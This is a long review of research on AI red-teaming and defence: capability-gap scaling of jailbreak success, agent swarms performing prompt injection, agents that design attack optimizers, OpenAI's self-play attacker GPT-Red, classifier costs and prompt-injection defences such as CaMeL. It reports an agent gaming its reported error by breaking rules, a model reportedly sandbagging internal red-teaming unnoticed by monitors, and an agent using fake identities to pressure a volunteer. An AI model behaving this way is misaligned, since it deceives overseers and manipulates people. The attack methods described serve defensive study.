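Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers followed four procedures modelled on human red-teamers and made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers had removed the attackers' refusal training because many would otherwise have refused to take part. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best procedure.

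They measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Moving from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for nearly twice as much as moving from 50% to 60%.

For most targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the gap changed. The median curve was

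logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. With a capability gap of +1, it succeeds on 72%, and with a gap of −1, on 7%. A curve fitted to one family of open models also predicted the results for closed reasoning models fairly well. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggested, probably because of heavy safety training, and the median curve leaves them out.

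Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They assumed that a person scores 89.8% on the exam and doesn't improve. The table applies their formula to that person and to an AI attacker that always matches its target.

| Target's score | Person fixed at 89.8% | AI attacker that matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 49% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 31% |
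| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 98% | 2% | 31% |

People become weaker attackers as the targets improve, because their own ability stays the same. An attacker built on the newest model improves along with the targets, so the capability gap doesn't widen. If a developer leaves an old model in service, the gap shifts in the attacker's favour. By the same formula, an equally capable attacker succeeds 31% of the time against a target that scores 85%, but an attacker that scores 95% succeeds about 79% of the time.

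The forecast for people is less certain than the trend for models, because an exam score is a crude measure of a red-teamer's skill. A skilled red-teamer remembers a trick that worked and tries it on the next request. Some evidence suggests that automation already helps. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, in which automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual attempts 47.6%. But the participants who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled.

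A model's general ability is also an imperfect measure of how well it attacks. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model specifically to attack, and it succeeded against open models with 31 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI also trains a specialized attacker, GPT-Red, to harden its own models.

### The trend on models from 2026

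The best recent test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It studied prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record a blood-pressure reading as well. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 attempts.

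| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The most capable attacker did best against every target, as the 2025 trend predicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted about three quarters of the attacks by Flash models but only a third of those by Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who had tested it only against Flash models would have greatly overestimated how safe it would soon be.

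The capability gap doesn't fully explain how often attacks succeed, though. If it did, every model would have the same success rate against itself, but these rates range from 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. Every attacker in the table also succeeded in at least 91% of scenarios against three capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. So general ability alone doesn't protect a target, and the differences probably depend a lot on how developers train their models to resist attacks.

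Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% to 34% with all 320 attempts. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it began each one without stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. A library of strategies prepared in advance raised Argon's success rate only from 65% to 66%, but raised that of the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker from 9% to 27%. Stronger attackers may therefore depend less on strategies that others have discovered.

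These figures overstate the danger to a live service, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and other external defences. The planted instructions were also harmless, which probably made the targets less likely to refuse. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defences on, agents running GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries each, compared with 2 of 80 for an earlier open-source attack.

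*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an automated jailbreak campaign against three closed Claude models. With no human expert involved, an attacking model drew 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. An answer counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. Most successes came within one or two rewrites of the prompt.

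Hundreds of separate harmful answers do not amount to a universal jailbreak, however, and FAR.AI's non-adaptive search found none for Fable 5.

### Agents that break a particular defence

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do a security researcher's work on adversarial examples. It has 75 defences for image classifiers, of which 51 are real research code and 24 come from a self-study course whose creators rewrote them to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a fixed limit. It breaks the defence if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

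| Agent | Real defences broken | Exercise-style defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Sonnet results date from March 2025. The other two come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that July. The agent that did best on the exercises in March did not do best on real code, so a high score on such exercises is weak evidence of what an agent can do to a real system.

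The attacks were already cheap in the March tests, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At the highest price, attacking all 51 real defences would cost about $191. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of them, so each success cost at most about $17.

Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 real defences, and in 20 of those cases it failed at the first step, getting the code running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 37% probably understates what they could do now. The size of the improvement is a guess, because the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

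*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, used an AI agent to attack Claude Code and Codex, two products that let a model edit files and run commands. The targets ran open-weight models in isolated environments. Before each attack, the attacking agent had to write down why it expected the attack to work and what result would prove it wrong. It kept only the explanations that repeated tests confirmed. It then got one attempt at each of a set of new tasks and succeeded in 47.0% of them on average, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier automated method.

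That 14-point lead somewhat overstates the new agent's advantage. Mao and colleagues also replayed the three benchmarks' published attacks without any search. By the same average, these succeeded about 37% of the time, more often than any earlier automated method in the study, and on one benchmark they did slightly better than the new agent. The agent's advantage over attacks that anyone could already download was therefore about 10 points.

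### Agents that design attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026), by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can improve the attack algorithms themselves. Each algorithm is an optimizer that searches for a short string of text to add to an input so that a model produces a chosen output.

The agent starts with 33 published optimizers and their scores. It proposes a new optimizer, writes the code, runs it under a fixed computing budget, and uses the result to decide what to try next. The researchers then test the resulting optimizers on cases the agent has never seen.

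One test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. Two independent runs of 100 experiments each produced optimizers that succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. Each final attack had a budget of 3 × 10^17 operations. A graphics processor that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 17 minutes, which costs less than a dollar at $3 an hour.

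In another experiment, the agents developed optimizers on three small models, with the artificial goal of making them output random text. The researchers then used the best optimizers to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The optimizers succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method had a success rate of 82%. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so their optimizers were not limited to the targets they were developed on.

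Better settings for the old methods might have achieved the same thing. To check, the researchers ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning parameters, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best result of those 2,500 trials by its sixth experiment. By its 82nd version, its error on the training cases was less than a tenth of Optuna's best. (The error measures how far the model is from producing the required text.)

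The agent-designed optimizers had a much smaller advantage on unseen cases across five models, where the average error fell from 2.51 with the best tuned older method to 1.85 with an agent-designed one. On one of the five models, Llama-2-7B, several tuned older methods beat every agent-designed optimizer in the comparison, even though the agent had used that model during development.

The result is limited to white-box attacks, which need the target's weights to calculate which changes to the text will help. An optimizer developed on one model worked on another, but only because the researchers had the second model's weights too. Companies that offer closed models don't release their weights.

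The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 got its training error down to 0.12. When it started with only one basic method and internet access, it got no lower than 2.12. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and were mainly ways to restart a stalled search. Matthew Green similarly thought that the AI attack on HAWK applied known tools much more thoroughly than people had. This may be enough for an attacker, since few defences have been tested against every combination of published methods. The researchers suspect that their set-up held the agents back, because an agent could test only complete attacks, not half-formed ideas.

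The agents still needed some supervision. Late in one run, the agent sharply reduced its reported error by breaking the rules, for example by exceeding the permitted text length and reusing earlier solutions, but its attacks did no better on unseen cases. An attacker who relied on the reported error would have paid for work that didn't improve the attacks on new cases.

One of the best agents ran on an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. The optimizers it designed also reached 100% success on Meta-SecAlign-70B, and on a smaller version of that model they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 84% for those designed by Claude Opus 4.6. Developers of closed models therefore can't prevent this kind of research by refusing to help with it.

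### Discovery costs on closed services

An attack on a closed service usually has to be black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let a coding agent rewrite a whole black-box attack program and compared this with more restricted searches against GPT-4.1. In the later part of the runs, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could only tune numbers, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could change anything in the program. As in *Claudini*, the agent achieved much more by redesigning the method than by tuning it.

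Two full runs cost $116 in total and took about 15 hours. The run against older models produced 579 successful prompts at about 7 cents each, and the run against two better-protected OpenAI models produced 258 at about 29 cents each. The resulting collections of prompts succeeded up to 91% of the time on older models, but the better collection reached only 12% on GPT-5.4 and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. Only about 29% of the prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again when the researchers resent them.

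So AI has already made it very cheap to discover attacks where safeguards are weak. The $116 isn't comparable to the $200,000 assumed earlier for months of expert work, because that work produced universal jailbreaks against some of the strongest classifiers in use. Such jailbreaks are also more useful to an attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI's attack gets past deployed safeguards without making the model's answers meaningfully worse. But people, not agents, designed that attack.

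The number of queries an agent needs may matter more than how much its time costs. AISI's attack would use up 3,300 accounts under the illustrative ban policy. Under the same policy, the 320 attempts that Kurakin and colleagues allowed would use up one account and part of a second, so bans would add little to the cost. But those attempts were made against a model with its classifiers switched off, and none of these studies measured how many queries an agent needs to find a universal jailbreak on a service with strong classifiers and ordinary account bans.

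## Who gains when defenders use the same AI?

A developer can have AI agents attack its own model before release, then train the model to resist the attacks they find. This raises attack cost, and the developer can search for attacks before outsiders do. The largest published attempt is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models and keeps for internal use.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

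*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The attacker trained mostly on prompt injection, both indirect, where the attack is hidden in material that an agent reads, and direct, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions in their own message.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

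1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker (such as leaking private data) and one place where the attacker may change the text.
2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, observes the responses and submits a final version.
3. The program gives GPT-Red no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
4. If the attack is valid, the defender carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
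5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. The run took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has documented.

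The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, was much better than people at the task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that came with the paper, reports that the attacker found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, none of which it had trained on. Human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write its attack without testing it, and better when it could query the target first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

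GPT-Red also compromised a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For the hardest tests, the researchers trained on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out some entire datasets and every task in which the model works as a coding agent.

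| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks absent from training | Resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red making new attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeds |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
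| All of GPT-Red's direct injections | About 0.05% succeed |

GPT-5.6 failed on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, so the model did not become safer just by refusing more.

Indirect injection remains harder to defend against than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. The gap seems to have persisted in the next generation. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on defense against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, though the second figure comes from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card.

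The success rates are low partly because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better. On the other hand, the competition test left out the protections that surround the model in a real product, and during training GPT-Red often had access to more of the target's workings than an outsider does.

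The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and images. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, so OpenAI's success with prompt injection had not solved the jailbreak problem.

### The falling price of defence

Developers can run more layers of protection if each one takes less computation. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version adds about 1%. It also refuses about 500 of every million harmless requests (0.05%), while the first version added about 3,800 refusals per million (0.38 percentage points).

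Most of the reduction in computation comes from a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity the model already produces while writing an answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

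Human red-teamers attacked four versions of the system. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, with the previous generation as 100 | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk attacks found | High-risk attacks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
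| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The newest system certainly uses less computation, but whether it is more robust is less certain, because red-teamers found so few attacks. If it were only as robust as the previous generation and every query had the same small chance of success, red-teamers would still have found at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers need by a factor of nearly 30 without making them easier to break by hand.

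A cheaper classifier removes a reason to leave traffic unprotected, though it doesn't by itself make an attack more expensive. Classifiers can also reduce what an attack is worth, since attackers often have to disguise their requests and the model's answers. One such disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. But AISI's automated attack avoided most of this loss, so defenders can't count on disguises reducing the value of an attack.

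### Computation on each side

A defender can also use more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make them answer 42. In many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had no special training against these attacks.

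Longer reasoning helped much less against harmful requests. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, even when the model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot make a vague law clear. This may also help explain why OpenAI has made more progress on prompt injection than on jailbreaks, since "ignore instructions in web pages" is a much clearer rule than "do not give harmful help".

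Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw the same benefit from longer reasoning in smaller open models, but it made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps more when the model is already fairly robust, and therefore recommends training on attacks first.

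Training uses the defender's compute once, rather than on every request as reasoning does. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much training protects a model. They repeatedly attacked a model, added the attacks to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

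The attacker still had the advantage when both sides added computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to succeed against a spam filter 2% of the time. At every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for defensive training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its own to double the attacker's.

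Larger models improved the defender's position, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. But the models had at most about 12 billion parameters, and most of the tests involved sorting text into two categories. Training against one attack also gave little protection when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to the beginning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, because it sets the compute for a training run that protects every user against the compute for attacking a single input.

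In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) show why a defender should look at the attack that needs the least computation. They measured the average computation needed to break a model on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives this figure for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
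|---|---|---|---|
| Search that uses the model's weights | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Another model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

An attacker would use templates, so the larger model's real improvement in robustness is 2.8 times, although it looks 20 times as robust against the first attack. Even with that improvement, 22.8 trillion operations take less than a tenth of a second on a processor that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second.

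Extra safety training also had uneven effects. It raised the computation needed to break Qwen3 with templates by about 16%, but the weight-based search broke the safety-trained version on half of the requests, which it had never done on the ordinary version. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small models with up to ten queries per request, so their absolute figures don't apply to leading commercial systems.

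### A race between two factors

A simple model describes what happens when AI lowers attack cost while better defences raise it. Let C₀ be the cost of an attack today, d the factor by which defences multiply it each year, and a the factor by which AI divides it. After t years, the cost is

C(t) = C₀ × (d/a)^t.

If an attack costs $10,000 today, with d = 4 and a = 10, then in two years it will cost $10,000 × (4/10)² = $1,600, even though the defences will be 16 times as strong. The table keeps a = 10 and varies d. All the figures are assumed.

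| Years from now | d = 1 (no new defences) | d = 4 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $100 | $1,600 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | $0.10 | $102 | $10,000 | $320,000 |

Only the ratio of d to a matters in the long run. With d = 4, a breakthrough that made attacks ten times as expensive today would delay the decline by two and a half years. That could be very useful, but the developer would then need another breakthrough.

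In cryptography, the defender can choose d. Adding four key bits a year gives d = 2^4 = 16, which more than offsets a = 10. Doubling a key from 128 to 256 bits squares the attacker's work, but in experiments by Howe and colleagues, doubling the defender's training computation did not even double the attacker's work. The developer of a safeguard instead has to find each year's improvement through research.

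Nobody has good estimates of d or a for deployed safeguards. The 40-fold rise that AISI measured between two models released six months apart implies a very large d, but it partly reflects the switch from a public attack to a new one. OpenAI reduced failures sixfold in only four months, but that measures success rate rather than cost. The studies of attacking agents mostly measure success against weaker safeguards, so they don't provide a value for a.

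The model also assumes that d and a are independent, but they may not be. In self-play, a better attacker gives the defender better training examples, and a better defender pushes the attacker to improve. If developers use AI for defence as heavily as attackers use it for attack, d may rise along with a. OpenAI is relying on this and plans to use each generation of models to train a stronger attacker for the next.

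### One success, many attempts

An attacker can fail many times and still win. GPT-Red succeeds against GPT-5.6 in under 4% of attempts on the competition's scenarios. If the rate were exactly 4% and attempts were independent, 25 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. At the 0.05% rate for direct injections, an attacker would need nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance. One success may also spread to other agents. Cross reports that OpenAI's red team found injections in simulated environments that made an agent copy them into its emails, files and messages, where other agents could read them.

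A defender, by contrast, has to cover every approach. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a defender who spreads a fixed amount of effort, c, over S combinations of attack techniques. Each combination gets c/S, so the attacker does better as S grows. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's pool form 2,211 pairs and 47,905 triples. A defender who spread the same effort over the triples instead of the pairs could give each triple less than a twentieth of what each pair would have received. Real defences do better than the model implies when training on some attacks helps against others. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted more than half of the strong attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

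Developers who host their own models have an important advantage because attacks have to pass through their systems. A developer who notices an attack can block it for every user at once, which spreads the cost of discovering it over fewer uses. If an attack costs $200,000 to discover and $330 per use, as assumed earlier, blocking it after ten uses instead of 1,000 raises the average cost per use from $530 to $20,330.

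Patching has limits, though. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had blocked, and a careful attacker may use a jailbreak too rarely for anyone to notice. A patch also comes too late if the model has already given someone instructions for a weapon.

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses most of this advantage. Later models can have better safeguards, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so d = 1 for those copies. In the example above, the cost of attacking such a copy falls to $100 in two years, compared with $1,600 for a hosted model whose developer keeps improving its defences. Published weights can also help people attack other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with half a billion parameters, and these worked on 15% of requests to a model with 8 billion. More computation did not raise that share much.

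Leading developers can also test their safeguards with stronger attackers than the public has, since the capability gap study found that more capable models generally make better attackers. A developer can use an unreleased model to find and fix weaknesses before outsiders are able to find them a few months later. This lead is temporary because attackers will eventually get equally capable models. *Claudini* also showed that agents running on publicly available models can do some useful attack research. Smaller developers don't have this lead and may face attackers who use better models than their own.

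A defender also has to be able to trust the model that does the testing. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's own model did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. When a model holds back, an attacker still has no working attack and knows to try another model, but a developer may see the lack of successful attacks as good news and release a system that is much easier to break than the tests suggest.

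## Which protections do not weaken as attackers get smarter?

When safeguards need constant improvement, a developer has to rely on the next round of testing. A protection would be more durable if being smarter did not help an attacker get past it. Each candidate can be tested by asking what a smarter attacker could still do.

### Friction and hard barriers

Friction makes an attack tedious, while a hard barrier removes the path the attacker would have taken. The difference matters more now because an AI agent can easily repeat a tedious step thousands of times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned in April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that protections relying mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries".

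Carlini and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit this to Linux's layered defences. The model did much better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws into an attack that gave it complete control. It built two further attacks from flaws that were already public. One cost less than $1,000 and the other less than $2,000, and each took under a day.

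The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, took the failed remote attacks as proof that layered defence had held. It had held against one model in one month of testing, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a remote attack. One of the hard barriers that Carlini and colleagues recommend failed in their own tests. The kernel loads at a random place in memory to hide its location from attackers, but they can still discover it. In at least one case, Mythos Preview used one flaw to find the location and others to finish the attack.

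Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) sorts everyday measures the same way. Rate limits, unusual network ports and login codes sent by text message count as friction. The hard barriers include login keys tied to hardware, access tokens that expire, and the absence of a network connection.

A small change can turn a protection that only delays attackers into one that limits their chance of success. Suppose a website issues a new six-digit login code every 30 seconds and allows five guesses at each. An attacker who keeps guessing has a 50% chance of getting in after about 139,000 codes, or 48 days. If the site instead locks the account after ten wrong guesses in total, the attacker's chance never exceeds one in 100,000, however patient it is. The drawback is that anyone can now lock the owner out by entering ten wrong codes.

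### Convincing lies at low cost

Attackers can also get past a barrier by deceiving the people who control it. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that digital security has long depended on scammers having to choose between deceiving a few people convincingly and approaching many people crudely. Companies trained their staff to look for bad grammar and generic greetings, which were signs that the attacker had saved effort. AI agents can write fluent, personal messages to thousands of people, so those signs are disappearing.

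If researching and deceiving one person costs $1,000 and works 5% of the time, an attacker needs to gain more than $20,000 from each success to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a gain of more than $20 is enough, and almost anyone becomes worth attacking.

Zafar and colleagues offer an argument but do not measure how often AI deception works. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a real attempt from July 2026. During a hacking test with internet access, an AI agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, but AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

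Zafar and colleagues recommend limits that work even if nobody spots the lie. An online marketplace can hold a payment until the buyer receives the keys to a flat, cap the size of each transaction, delay large transfers, and expand new accounts' privileges slowly. A more convincing lie doesn't shorten a three-day wait. But an attacker can tell more lies, and 1,000 frauds capped at $500 each can still add up to $500,000. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that building trust slowly does little against an AI that secretly relays messages between two people who already trust each other.

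Some security researchers think alarm about AI distracts from measures that already work. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that attacks spread automatically long before language models existed. Intruders were also getting faster before ChatGPT appeared, and by 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they compromised. MalwareTech's main advice is to keep valuable credentials where an intruder on an employee's computer cannot reach them. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) also recommends giving each component only the access it needs and putting devices that nobody can patch behind restrictive firewalls.

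MalwareTech's view of AI attackers is partly out of date. It cites a test in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulated attack that every earlier model had failed to complete. But these networks were vulnerable and had no active defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include them. The case for the established controls therefore rests more on how they work than on trials against AI. MalwareTech and Anthropic disagree about how serious the threat is but recommend much the same controls, which also supports the case.

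### Certified robustness

Certificates hold against an attacker of any ability, but exact ones are too slow to compute for large image networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee that works for a network of any size. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a few of the answers.

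If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, receive the winning label, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the copies are labelled "panda". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is about 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

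This radius is very small. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, each value can move by only about 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

The radius grows slowly with more computation. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident of a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten billion copies would raise that only to about 6.1σ. Adding more noise can also enlarge the radius, but it obscures the image, so the network makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images.

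A smarter attacker would go outside the radius, for example by rotating the picture or covering part of it. This is even easier with text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a filter that deletes words from the end of a prompt one at a time and checks each shortened version. If the filter recognizes the original harmful request, adding up to 20 words to the end cannot hide it, because one of the 20 shortened versions is the original. But if the attacker may insert 20 words anywhere, and the resulting prompt is 100 words long, the filter has to check about 5 × 10^20 versions. No certificate of this kind covers an attacker who rewords the request until the filter no longer recognizes it.

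### Giving untrusted text no authority

Another approach is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what it can do when they succeed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, a defence against prompt injection called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in some shared notes.

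1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. A second model reads the notes. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, such as "send confidential reports only to colleagues".

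If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, nothing happens, because the plan contains no such step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the injection can only alter the value that the second model returns. It might replace the real address with the attacker's, which the policy check is meant to catch.

CaMeL already assumes that the attacker controls everything the reading model returns, so a more persuasive attacker gains nothing more. Gemini 4 Argon eventually fooled Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of the scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Even a 100% success rate against CaMeL's reading model would not let an attacker add a step to the plan.

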